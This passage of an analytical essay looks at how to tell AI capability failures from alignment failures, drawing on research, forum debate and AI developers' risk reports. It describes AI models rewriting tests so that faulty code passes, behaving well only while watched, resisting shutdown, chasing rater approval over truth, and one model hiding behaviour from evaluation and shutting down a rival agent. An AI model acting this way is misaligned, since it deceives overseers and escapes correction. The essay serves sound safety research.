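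But in 21 attempts, the agent's own check showed the problem, and none of its four submissions fixed it. The agent might not have noticed the problem, might not have known how to fix it, or might have been aiming at something else. The smallest open models mostly failed before their aims could make any difference, so their low scores are weak evidence about alignment.

### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

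Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them. Their argument applies to any agent. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which states what it wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour, mistakes included. An observer sees only the resulting policy,

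π = p(R).

Suppose two coding agents are given a faulty program. Each can either patch the symptom, which makes one more test pass and ends the job, or look for the underlying fault, which achieves nothing at first but then allows a repair that makes ten more tests pass.

| Agent | Value of a patch | Value of a repair | Planning | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 1 | 10 | Considers only the next step | Patches |
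| Corner-cutting | 1 | 0 | Perfect | Patches |

The short-sighted agent has the goals its designers intended, but it compares only immediate gains, so it chooses the patch, with a gain of 1, over the repair, with a gain of 0. The corner-cutting agent could plan the repair but doesn't value it, so it also chooses the patch. An observer who sees only the patch can't tell the first agent's capability failure from the second agent's alignment failure.

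Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this problem arises for every policy, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the policy. Watching the agent in more situations wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in all of them.

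Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either. One can reverse the goal in a sensible explanation of someone's behaviour, so that everything the person valued becomes something to avoid, and then add a planner that reverses every goal before acting on it. The two reversals cancel out, so the new explanation produces the same behaviour and is hardly more complicated than the old one.

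Some silly explanations are even simpler, such as that the person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment. Armstrong and Mindermann show that these are close to the simplest possible, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program in a reasonable programming language. They only conjecture that sensible explanations are more complicated, and they support this with informal arguments.

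They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People routinely make such assumptions about each other. When a chess player leaves a queen undefended, spectators assume it was an oversight, though a wish to lose would explain the move equally well.

### What prompting and fine-tuning add

When an AI system fails at a task, researchers can change its prompt or fine-tune a copy and see whether it then succeeds. Shah and colleagues provisionally define a model as capable of a task if researchers can quickly tune it to do the task well, compared with teaching it from scratch. If a model fails at a task it is capable of in this sense, lack of ability isn't the explanation.

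The tool-search experiment in the previous section is a good example, since a one-line hint was enough to show that Qwen3 32B could search.

A hint would also tell the two coding agents apart. If someone tells them where the fault is, the repair is only one step away. The short-sighted agent then compares 10 with 1 and makes the repair, while the corner-cutting agent still patches.

However, the hint rules out only one explanation. A third agent might plan perfectly and value a repair at 1, but value a patch at 2 while the fault is unknown and at 0 once it is known. Like the short-sighted agent, it would patch without the hint and repair with it. Such values would be very odd, which is a good reason to dismiss this explanation, but doing so relies on the kind of judgment about likely goals that Armstrong and Mindermann say we need.

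The method has practical limits too. Fine-tuning can teach a model something new as well as draw out what it already knew, and researchers have no agreed limit on how much tuning counts as "quick". If tuning fails, the model may still have the ability, because the researchers may have chosen a poor tuning method. Success shows only that the model had the ability, not what it was aiming at when it failed. Before calling a failure goal misgeneralisation, Shah and colleagues also look for another non-trivial task on which the agent's behaviour was close to optimal.

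Looking inside the model could provide more evidence. Christiano argued that this should work better for malign failures than for benign ones, because a malign failure requires intelligence, and a system acquires intelligence only in parts that training has exercised. Researchers could therefore study those parts on ordinary training examples, without guessing which new situation would cause trouble. Inspection can still mislead, since someone who examined only the CoinRun agent's critic would have wrongly expected the agent to stop at the wall.

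### Sorting failures by consistency

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, take a different approach, measuring how consistently a model fails. They give it the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Roughly, bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. Their main measure, which they call error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance, with both totals taken over all the questions:

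error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error.

It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Suppose a coding agent attempts a task 30 times and passes one test 27 times. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, its average score is 0.9 and its mean squared error is 0.1. Bias² accounts for 0.01 of this error and variance for 0.09, so error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 90%. If the agent had passed only 3 times, bias² would be 0.81 and variance would still be 0.09, so error-incoherence would be 10%.

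The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and much weaker than today's best models. The tasks included science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) and questions about topics such as the model being disconnected. Each model attempted each question or repair at least 30 times.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning, or with the number of actions it took, across all these kinds of task. This was only partly because harder questions take longer. When the researchers split the attempts at each GPQA question or SWE-bench repair into a shorter and a longer half, the longer attempts were much less consistent, although about equally successful. But instructing models to reason for longer made most of them slightly more consistent, perhaps because they had more chance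 to correct mistakes.

As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew. The researchers infer that larger networks learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

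Averaging several answers reduces variance without changing bias. If bias² is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, error-incoherence is 75%. Averaging ten independent answers cuts the variance to 0.03 and error-incoherence to about 23%. But averaging can't correct an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a database.

Hägele and colleagues therefore expect failures on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They make an exception for objectives that developers specify badly. As models improve, other errors should shrink, and faults in the objective could become the main source of error.

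### Are inconsistent failures capability failures?

The split between bias and variance doesn't match the one between wrong aims and poor skills. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the forum writer RobertM points out that a model can be consistently wrong because it lacks an ability. This is probably why the smallest networks in the experiment with the mathematical function had so much bias. The coding agent that passed 3 times out of 30 may also just be bad at the task. An alignment failure can be inconsistent too, as when an agent cheats in one run out of five.

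RobertM also objects that the share of error that is "incoherent" doesn't measure how large or dangerous the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 may be extremely capable, even though almost all its error is "incoherent". One of the paper's authors partly agreed, replying that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. The revised version uses the term "error-incoherence" instead.

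A system that deliberately behaves well during tests is a harder case. Sohl-Dickstein, another co-author, replied that such a system fits the framework easily because it consistently brings about an outcome its designers don't want, which the framework counts as bias. But RobertM, replying to a different reader, noted that such a system would look friendly while anyone was measuring it. The classification may be right in principle, but researchers can't apply it until the system reveals its aim.

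The test questions may also explain the finding about longer reasoning. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the answer choices look plausible than a short one can. Longer attempts would then vary more whatever model was answering. This explanation fits multiple-choice tests better than software repair, where the agent has no list of answers to choose from.

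One reader defended the paper's relevance by arguing that if skills carry over to new situations better than aims do, a strong agent with the wrong aim should usually fail the same way each time, as the CoinRun agents did. Inconsistent failures would then be some evidence against the idea that skills carry over better.

The evidence is weak, as the same reader accepted. Most of the tests were ordinary exams and coding tasks, and Hägele and colleagues believe the objectives in these tests were not meaningfully misspecified. The tests therefore offered few chances to detect a wrong aim, whereas the CoinRun researchers exposed one by moving the coin.

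Measuring consistency could still help diagnose a failure if researchers combined it with prompting and fine-tuning. They could repeat a task to find the mistakes a model makes every time, then test whether a hint in the prompt or fine-tuning on a few examples removed them. If a mistake disappeared that easily, the model probably had the ability already, and researchers could start looking for what goal it had been pursuing instead.

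## Will capability failures mend themselves while alignment failures persist?

Many alignment researchers give alignment failures priority because they expect other people to fix most capability failures anyway. The argument runs as follows:

1. Competence helps with nearly every goal.
2. Agents, training processes and developers therefore all push AI systems towards competence.
3. Nothing pushes equally hard towards the goal that a system's designers intended.
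4. So as AI progresses, capability failures become rarer, while alignment failures persist and become more harmful.
5. Other things being equal, safety researchers should therefore work on alignment failures first.

In a discussion of Mikulik's two axes, one alignment researcher suggested, as an expectation and not a finding, that capability failures might go away with scale while alignment failures got worse. The researcher thought the distinction was useful because it could help identify important, neglected research.

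Suppose people give a coding agent 1,000 tasks. It is competent at 600 of them, and in 2% of those it skilfully does something nobody intended, such as rewriting a test so that a faulty program passes. That makes 400 capability failures and 12 alignment failures. A later agent is competent at 990 of the same tasks. If it still has the wrong aim in 2% of those, it has 10 capability failures and about 20 alignment failures. Alignment failures would then have risen from about 3% of all failures to about two-thirds.

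The number of alignment failures rises in this example only because the 2% rate stays fixed. If the rate fell below about 1.2%, the better agent would have fewer than 12. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether progress makes wrong aims rarer as well as making systems more competent. The damage from each failure also matters, and it will probably grow because people give more authority to systems that work well.

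*The Hot Mess of AI* doesn't settle this, because its tests offered few chances to detect a wrong aim.

### Why aims might not improve along with skills

In 2022, Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that capabilities generalise further than alignment. He expects that some AI will eventually master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without being explicitly trained for the most skilled things it does. Humans similarly reached the Moon even though evolution never selected them for rocket engineering.

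Soares's explanation is that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. Those lessons share a simple logical structure, much as the same arithmetic works for apples and money. Soares therefore compares competence to an "attractor well", a hollow that a ball rolls into from many starting points. But a competent system could be optimising for anything, and Soares sees no equally strong pull towards what its designers want.

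Evolution is the main example. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and it gave them hunger and sexual desire, which helped them do so. When their descendants became clever enough to understand evolution, they invented condoms and kept eating because they enjoyed good food, not to have more offspring.

Soares also makes the stronger claim that growing competence will break alignment that had seemed to work. For example, a company might train an AI in many video games to let certain characters remove it from the game. The AI complies every time, and the company concludes that it will accept being shut down. Later the AI becomes able to reason well about situations far outside its training. It then recognizes that shutdown would prevent it from achieving its goal, and this incentive overrides the trained habit. Soares calls this kind of leap in generality a "sharp left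 turn".

The case for putting alignment first requires only that many pressures correct a system's skills while none correct its goals. It doesn't need the stronger claim, which is hard to test. Soares doesn't count a language model's good answers to moral questions as much evidence either way, and admits that people who are sceptical now may remain so until it is too late. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change Soares's mind, and perhaps so could systems that passed important thresholds without such a turn.

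Critics reply that the abilities models have gained so far, such as accurate translation, have not undone the training that made them helpful. Defenders answer that these were fairly small advances, and that the danger comes from a large leap in which models gain many abilities at once. If so, a good record over small advances is only weak evidence about a large leap. The comparison with evolution is weak evidence too, since natural selection had no foresight. Soares accepts that people have a better chance than it did, because they can anticipate the problem and change their training methods.

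In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the same institute, gave another version of the argument, based on feedback. He argued that a system with a false belief makes predictions that turn out wrong, which training can correct, but that an unintended goal that happens to earn the same reward as the intended one produces no error to correct.

Suppose two coding agents both believe that a function sorts a list, when it actually shuffles the list. Their programs fail, and training corrects both agents. Now suppose that one agent wants the software to work and the other wants the tests to pass. As long as the tests pass exactly when the software works, both agents write the same programs and earn the same reward, so training does not favour one goal over the other.

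This contrast has exceptions. Training won't correct a false belief that never affects the reward, and it will correct an unintended goal that lowers the reward. Moving the coin in a few CoinRun training levels corrected such a goal, but the researchers first had to suspect that the agents might learn the wrong one.

False beliefs need less of this help. If a belief matters to an agent's plans, being wrong about it makes the agent do worse by its own standards, so the agent has a reason to find and fix the mistake. It has no such reason to fix an unintended goal, because having that goal doesn't make it do worse by its own standards.

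### Three sources of pressure

An agent's own aims are the least dependable source of pressure towards competence, because a useful skill may not be worth learning and current models show little sign of seeking abilities. If this were the only pressure, many capability failures could last indefinitely.

The claim that nothing pushes a system towards the intended goal is most convincing for agents, because an agent has an instrumental reason to keep whatever final goal it already has. If that goal is wrong, the agent would have no reason to fix it and might resist people who tried.

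Training strengthens almost any skill that raises the reward, provided the model already succeeds some of the time. It also pushes the model towards the intended goal when people reward the right behaviour. But people make mistakes when they give rewards, and those mistakes can reinforce a wrong goal.

Suppose people rate a model's answers to 1,000 questions, and on 50 of them they would approve a convincing wrong answer and reject the true one. A model that aims at the truth can get at most 950 approvals, while one that aims at approval can get all 1,000, but only if it can tell which 50 questions the raters get wrong. A weak model can't, so it gains nothing by aiming at approval. Once the model is skilled enough to spot the raters' mistakes, training starts to favour aiming at approval over aiming at the truth.

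In this example the alignment failure appears because the model has improved. Better raters could prevent it, but they would have to improve along with the model.

It is also hard to tell whether training has improved a model's aims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks that their training may simply have taught the models to game. Models can game tests of skill too, but customers soon notice if a model can't program, while they may never notice that a well-behaved model has the wrong aim.

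AI companies train coding because customers pay for it and because it speeds up their own research. In November, METR concluded that progress at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, where they measured progress by scores on well-specified tests. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Still, a company that expects a speedup anywhere near this large has a strong reason to fix its models' programming failures.

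Companies also have good commercial reasons to fix alignment failures that buyers see, because customers don't want a coding agent that ignores instructions or deletes databases. Companies have less reason to fix misbehaviour that is rare or hidden, or that mainly harms someone other than the buyer.

If an agent misbehaves in one task out of 100, a customer who runs 1,000 tasks will encounter the problem about ten times. If it misbehaves in one task out of a million, about 99.9% of such customers will never encounter the problem. Across a billion tasks, the agent would still misbehave about 1,000 times, and some of those tasks might involve a power grid or the training of the next model.

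Companies sometimes pay for safety that customers haven't asked for. In a reply reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists measures that cost the company money. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Its filters against biological weapons also block some legitimate research, and competitors advertise their models as more permissive.

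These measures mainly protect against people who misuse models, not against models with unintended aims. But Cotra reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some reinforcement learning after a series of misalignment incidents. Developers are therefore under some pressure to make models' aims safe, but this often conflicts with commercial demand, which favours better coding.

### An argument without ambitious agents

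Commercial demand alone supports the case for putting alignment first, even if no model ever tries to acquire capabilities itself. Developers train competence and fix the capability failures customers notice because customers pay for competence, but customers pay much less for protection against unintended aims that rarely show. A system may therefore become very competent while still having an unintended aim, and by then its users may have trusted it with much more.

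Alignment failures can occur in systems that don't seek capabilities. Training gave the CoinRun agents both their skill and their wrong goal, and commercial developers could produce the same combination by training a model to write software that passes its tests.

Convergence still matters in this version, but it occurs among companies, which have reason to train models to code whatever the companies' own aims are. They don't have the same reason to look for a rare fault in a model's aims, especially if a competitor could release its model first.

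If models don't seek new abilities, the argument predicts progress only in abilities that someone will pay for, or that transfer from those abilities. Tests before release also become more informative, since the models won't acquire new abilities later on their own initiative.

The conclusion also depends on the market. A law that made companies pay for rare harms to outsiders would give them more reason to look for hidden faults, even if the models stayed the same. If customers lost interest in a skill, failures in it might stop becoming rarer. The phrase "mend themselves" is a little misleading, because companies pay people to fix capability failures.

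### Could competence improve an agent's aims?

Soares's argument assumes that an agent's competence does not correct its goal. Paul Christiano has suggested that this may be false if the goal is roughly right to begin with. An agent that wants to help its users but misunderstands them would want to understand them better.

Suppose an assistant is trying to give a user what the user wants, and it is 70% sure the user wants a short report. The right kind of report is worth 10 points, the wrong kind is worth 0, and interrupting the user to ask loses 1 point. The assistant can expect 7 points if it writes a short report without asking, and 9 if it asks first. It therefore has a reason to ask, and any mistake about the user's wishes is an ordinary false belief that it would like to correct.

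This is a good reply to Yudkowsky's contrast. If an agent's goal is to do what its users want, then what they want is a fact about the world, and evidence can correct the agent's beliefs about it. Much of the remaining alignment problem would then be capability failures, which the pressures towards competence should help to fix. In 2017, Christiano described a broad basin of attraction in which an agent sufficiently willing to accept correction would help people make it more willing.

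The reply works only for agents that start inside the basin, and nobody knows how wide the basin is. As a rough illustration, suppose an agent's aims are wrong in 10% of situations. If each round of improvement halves the error, it falls to about 0.3% after five rounds. If each round instead increases the error by half, it grows to about 76%. Christiano's view resembles the first case and Soares's the second, because Soares expects an agent's incentive to survive to weaken its willingness to accept shutdown.

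An agent's interest in its users doesn't show which case applies. A system whose only goal was approval would also benefit from knowing what its users believed, what they would check and what they would overlook. Understanding people helps with almost any goal that involves them, including deceiving them.

Another researcher, Beren Millidge, argued in 2024 that alignment probably generalises further than capabilities. One reason is that judging work is usually easier than doing it. Someone who couldn't build a bridge can still tell when one has collapsed. Similarly, developers can often train a reward model by adding fairly little to a language model, whereas training the model to produce good work takes much more effort.

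Millidge also points out that pre-training text contains a lot of information about what people value, so models learn to make reasonable moral judgments without much special training. An agent that isn't sure whether an action is good can usually avoid harm by not acting, but inaction can't make up for a missing skill, such as the ability to repair a program.

These are good reasons to expect models to *recognise* what people want in unfamiliar situations, but weaker evidence that models will aim at it. A fraudster may understand a victim's wishes without wanting to fulfil them. When a prompt gets around a model's safety training, the model usually remains as skilled as before, which suggests that restraint can fail while skills remain intact. But such prompts are deliberate attacks, so they don't show that restraint would fail in ordinary use.

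The two sides also mean different things by "generalise further". Millidge is largely asking whether a model that has learned human values can apply them in new situations, while Soares is asking whether the kind of training that produces general competence will also produce the intended goal. Both could be right, because a model could judge new situations much as people do and still pursue approval instead of the intended goal.

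Good judgment would still help developers train better aims. In the example with 1,000 questions, a reward model that reduced the raters' mistakes from 50 to 5 would cut the reward for aiming at approval to a tenth. Millidge has also argued that developers could use artificial training text to shape a model's values early, before it knows how to deceive. These methods could create some of the pressure that Soares thinks is missing, but developers would have to choose to use them despite their drawbacks. For example, an agent that leaves doubtful actions alone is less useful to an impatient customer.

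### When inability is the main safeguard

A safety case can depend on capability failures. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers the models the company had on 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model for internal use. Part of the report considers whether a misaligned model could exploit its access to an organisation's systems in ways that might lead to a catastrophe, such as by sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers.

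Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low", according to the Japanese technology site ITmedia. Mythos 5 had shut down a rival agent in a controlled test where several agents competed in the same workspace. It had also hidden some of its unwanted behaviour from evaluation.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was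 weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it assesses the company's evidence and is not an independent test of the models. It also doesn't show that the models had dangerous aims, since a system can be aligned even if evidence of its alignment is lacking.

If METR is right about why the risk was low, that reason will weaken as the models improve. Put simply,

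risk = chance of a dangerous aim × chance of success with that aim.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has a dangerous aim, and a 1% chance that a model with such an aim would achieve it. The risk is then 0.02%. If better planning and programming raise the chance of success to 50%, the risk becomes 1%. To bring it back to 0.02%, developers would have to cut the chance of a dangerous aim fifty-fold, to 0.04%. Alternatively, they could add safeguards that kept the chance of success low even for a very capable model.

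METR had already based its view of a risk partly on what Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 couldn't do, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In a May 2026 review, METR considered a different danger, that Claude Opus 4.6 might automate AI research with catastrophic results. It agreed that the risk was very low because the model was not capable enough, but found Anthropic's own evidence for this inadequate.

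By November the margin looked smaller. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The pace of progress determines how long AI models' inability can remain the main safeguard. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that this pace also determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase. McCandlish added that METR thought development could accelerate further by default, although AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

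It is also getting harder to show that a model can't do something dangerous. Evaluators need a test that the model fails, and they need to know that it was trying. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved. Anthropic lists as a limitation the possibility that relevant abilities and tendencies will change suddenly with scale. If that happened, a developer that relied mainly on the model's inability might have to replace that safeguard at short notice, with better evidence about the model's aims or with controls that would work even if those aims were wrong.

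## When do capability failures deserve priority?

The argument for putting alignment first assumes that other people will fix most capability failures anyway. But some of these failures have lasted for years, and people get hurt in the meantime.

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, complained that deployed AI systems often do not work. Scholars, journalists and policymakers, they argued, tend to ask whether a system is ethical without first asking whether it does its job. They studied a set of cases and sorted the failures into four types:

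- Impossible tasks, which no engineering could make work. An example would be software for identifying criminals from photographs of their faces.
- Engineering failures, where developers design or build a system badly or leave out a safety feature.
- Post-deployment failures, where a system passes its tests but breaks down in real use.
- Communication failures, where the seller exaggerates what the system can do.

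Better AI would prevent only some of these. No model can detect guilt from a face, because a face doesn't contain that information, and making a product more capable gives its seller no reason to stop exaggerating what it can do.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a tool that the health-software company Epic sold for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. This was a failure of capability rather than the result of a hidden aim, and patients were relying on the tool.

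### Has reliability kept pace with accuracy?

Even a system that usually works can be hard to rely on. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an Air Canada chatbot that told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and a tribunal made the airline pay.

Rabanser and colleagues wanted to know whether such failures become rarer as models improve. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, five times each. The researchers then averaged three scores, each between 0 and 1:

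- Consistency: does the agent get similar results, in similar ways and at similar cost, when it repeats a task?
- Robustness: does it still succeed when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rewords the request?
- Predictability: does its stated confidence match its results?

They reported the severity of failures separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

One part of the consistency score shows why accuracy isn't enough. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

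(2p − 1)².

Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of attempts. One always succeeds at 60 out of 100 tasks and always fails at the other 40, so it scores 1. The other succeeds 60% of the time at every task and scores 0.04. People could give the first agent its 60 tasks and do the rest themselves, but they couldn't safely leave any task to the second.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the results. The table compares the least and most accurate of the 15 agents.

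| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Reliability has clearly lagged behind accuracy, though the raw scores exaggerate this a little because a score that starts at 0.69 can't rise very far. It is fairer to compare how far each score falls short of perfect. The most accurate agent fails about a quarter as often as the least accurate one, while its reliability shortfall is about half as large.

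Most of that gain came from predictability, which the researchers measure with the Brier score. This score improves with accuracy even if an agent can't tell which of its answers are wrong. For example, an agent that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence scores 0.75, while one that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence scores 0.84.

Discrimination measures that skill directly. It is the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and the most accurate agent scored barely higher.

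This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the convergence thesis. Knowing when one is likely to be wrong would help with almost any goal, yet this ability has not developed alongside the others. The usual reward in RLVR may be part of the reason, because a model gets no more for admitting it doesn't know than for answering wrongly. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns some reward on average, so training will favour guessing. If a wrong answer lost as much reward as a right one gained, guessing would raise the expected reward only when the model had a better than even chance of being right.

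Newer models break rules less often, and their average confidence is closer to their average success rate. But according to Princeton University, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can attempt a task in more ways.

*New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about an earlier version of the study, explains how they could be wrong. If reliability kept rising in a straight line, it would reach 100% in about three years. They doubt this will happen, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. They also accept that unpredictable errors would stop mattering if they became rare enough, but they think agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. An agent that handles a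 million payments a year would make 10,000 mistakes at 99% accuracy and 10 at 99.999%.

The study covers only two benchmarks, each with one set of supporting software, and developers have since released stronger models. It is good evidence that reliability lagged behind accuracy over those two years, but weaker evidence about how long the gap will last.

The gap matters more when nobody checks the agent's work. An agent that fails unpredictably at one task in ten can still be a useful coding assistant if a programmer reviews its code, but it would be a poor choice for issuing refunds or managing a database by itself.

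### When nobody can easily check the work

Developers can probably improve reliability by measuring it and training for it, but this is harder when they can't tell good work from bad. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

Training favours good work more strongly when graders can better distinguish it from bad work. Suppose software tests pass 99% of correct programs and 5% of faulty ones. If a pass earns 1 point, a correct program earns 0.94 points more than a faulty one on average, so training strongly favours correct programs. Suppose reviewers, whose approval also earns 1 point, approve 60% of sound research papers and 50% of unsound ones that look plausible. Sound papers then earn only 0.10 points more on average. If the reviewers liked confident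 claims enough to approve 65% of the unsound papers, training would favour bad research.

The carelessness of these reviewers is realistic. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

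Kirgis and colleagues therefore used better-informed judges. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, computing power for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on the same questions, and they reviewed the agents' results.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like those of the original researchers, then dropped them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

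The agents also had plenty of warning. The researchers had told them to get AI reviews of their drafts, and in dozens of rounds these self-reviews never recommended acceptance. Many of the criticisms matched those the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of changing the research.

A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, produced nearly all the same problems. Still, two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), an essay about the study, adds that the study's researchers are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI. They included collaborators who disagreed with them, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models.

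The result is compatible with AI's recent success in mathematics, where a computer can often check the proof. It also suggests that the three pressures towards competence are all weaker in open-ended work. The training signal is poor, customers can't easily judge the quality of the work, and an agent that can't tell that its approach has failed has no reason to look for a better one.

This could be bad for safety research in particular. Much capabilities research tries to improve a number, such as a benchmark score or the cost of training a model, so agents can try many ideas and keep what works. Alignment research often has no such number. If AI makes half of a project a hundred times faster and can't help with the other half, the whole project goes only about twice as fast, while a field with more checkable work would speed up much more.

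Researchers can sometimes turn an alignment problem into a checkable one. Kirgis and colleagues mention an experiment in which agents beat human experts at using weaker models to train stronger ones. Researchers care about this problem because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

### Wrong answers about alignment

In 2025, the alignment researcher Abram Demski argued that AI-written alignment research could be dangerous even if the AI had no bad intentions, because the research could be "slop", work that looks plausible but is wrong.

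Suppose a company asks its best model how to align the next one. The model tries to help and writes a convincing proposal with a subtle mistake. The company's researchers miss it, follow the proposal and build a more capable system with the wrong aim. The first model's capability failure has then caused an alignment failure in its successor. Working only on the first model's aims would not have prevented this, because those aims were fine.

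Demski therefore wanted researchers to look for ways to make AI less prone to such mistakes. One reader objected that this would help capabilities research just as much, so the gap between safety and capabilities would stay the same or grow, and everyone would have less time to react. The reader also doubted that removing false solutions would slow companies down, since people who want reasons for confidence can find plenty of others.

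Demski agreed that the work would probably speed up capabilities, but thought it too simple to compare safety and capabilities on a single scale. In Demski's view, disaster follows a series of mistakes, and better AI would help everyone make fewer of them. Demski compared doing the work to giving a reckless teenager magic shoes that improve both speed and judgment. The teenager might reach a cliff edge sooner but would be more likely to stop.

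Whether making AI less error-prone reduces the overall risk depends on how much it lowers the risk per generation and how much it speeds up development. Suppose a company builds five generations of AI, and each has a 10% chance of containing a disastrous mistake. The company has a 59% chance of avoiding one. If less error-prone AI cuts the risk to 2% per generation but lets the company build ten generations in the same period, that chance rises to about 82%. If the risk falls only to 5%, the chance is about 60%, so the extra speed cancels nearly all the benefit. At that same 5% risk, building 15 generations instead of ten lowers the chance to 46%.

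So the objection is strongest against general improvements in reasoning, which would help with everything. It is weaker against narrower ones, such as training a model to find gaps in safety arguments or to admit when it can't judge a proposal.

### Which safety scores rise with capability?

Researchers could try to avoid this problem by working only on things that general progress won't fix. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compares models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability to identify what those things are. The term means presenting an advance in capabilities as an advance in safety.

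They collected 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined each model's results into a single capability score. They weighted the tests so that the score captured as much of the difference between models as possible (about 71%). They then calculated the rank correlation between that score and the models' scores on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

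| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Gives the kind of replies people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answers very hard science questions | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Treats different groups alike | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| States accurate levels of confidence | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
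| Resists an automated method of getting around safety training | TAP | −42.8% |
| Behaves ethically in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
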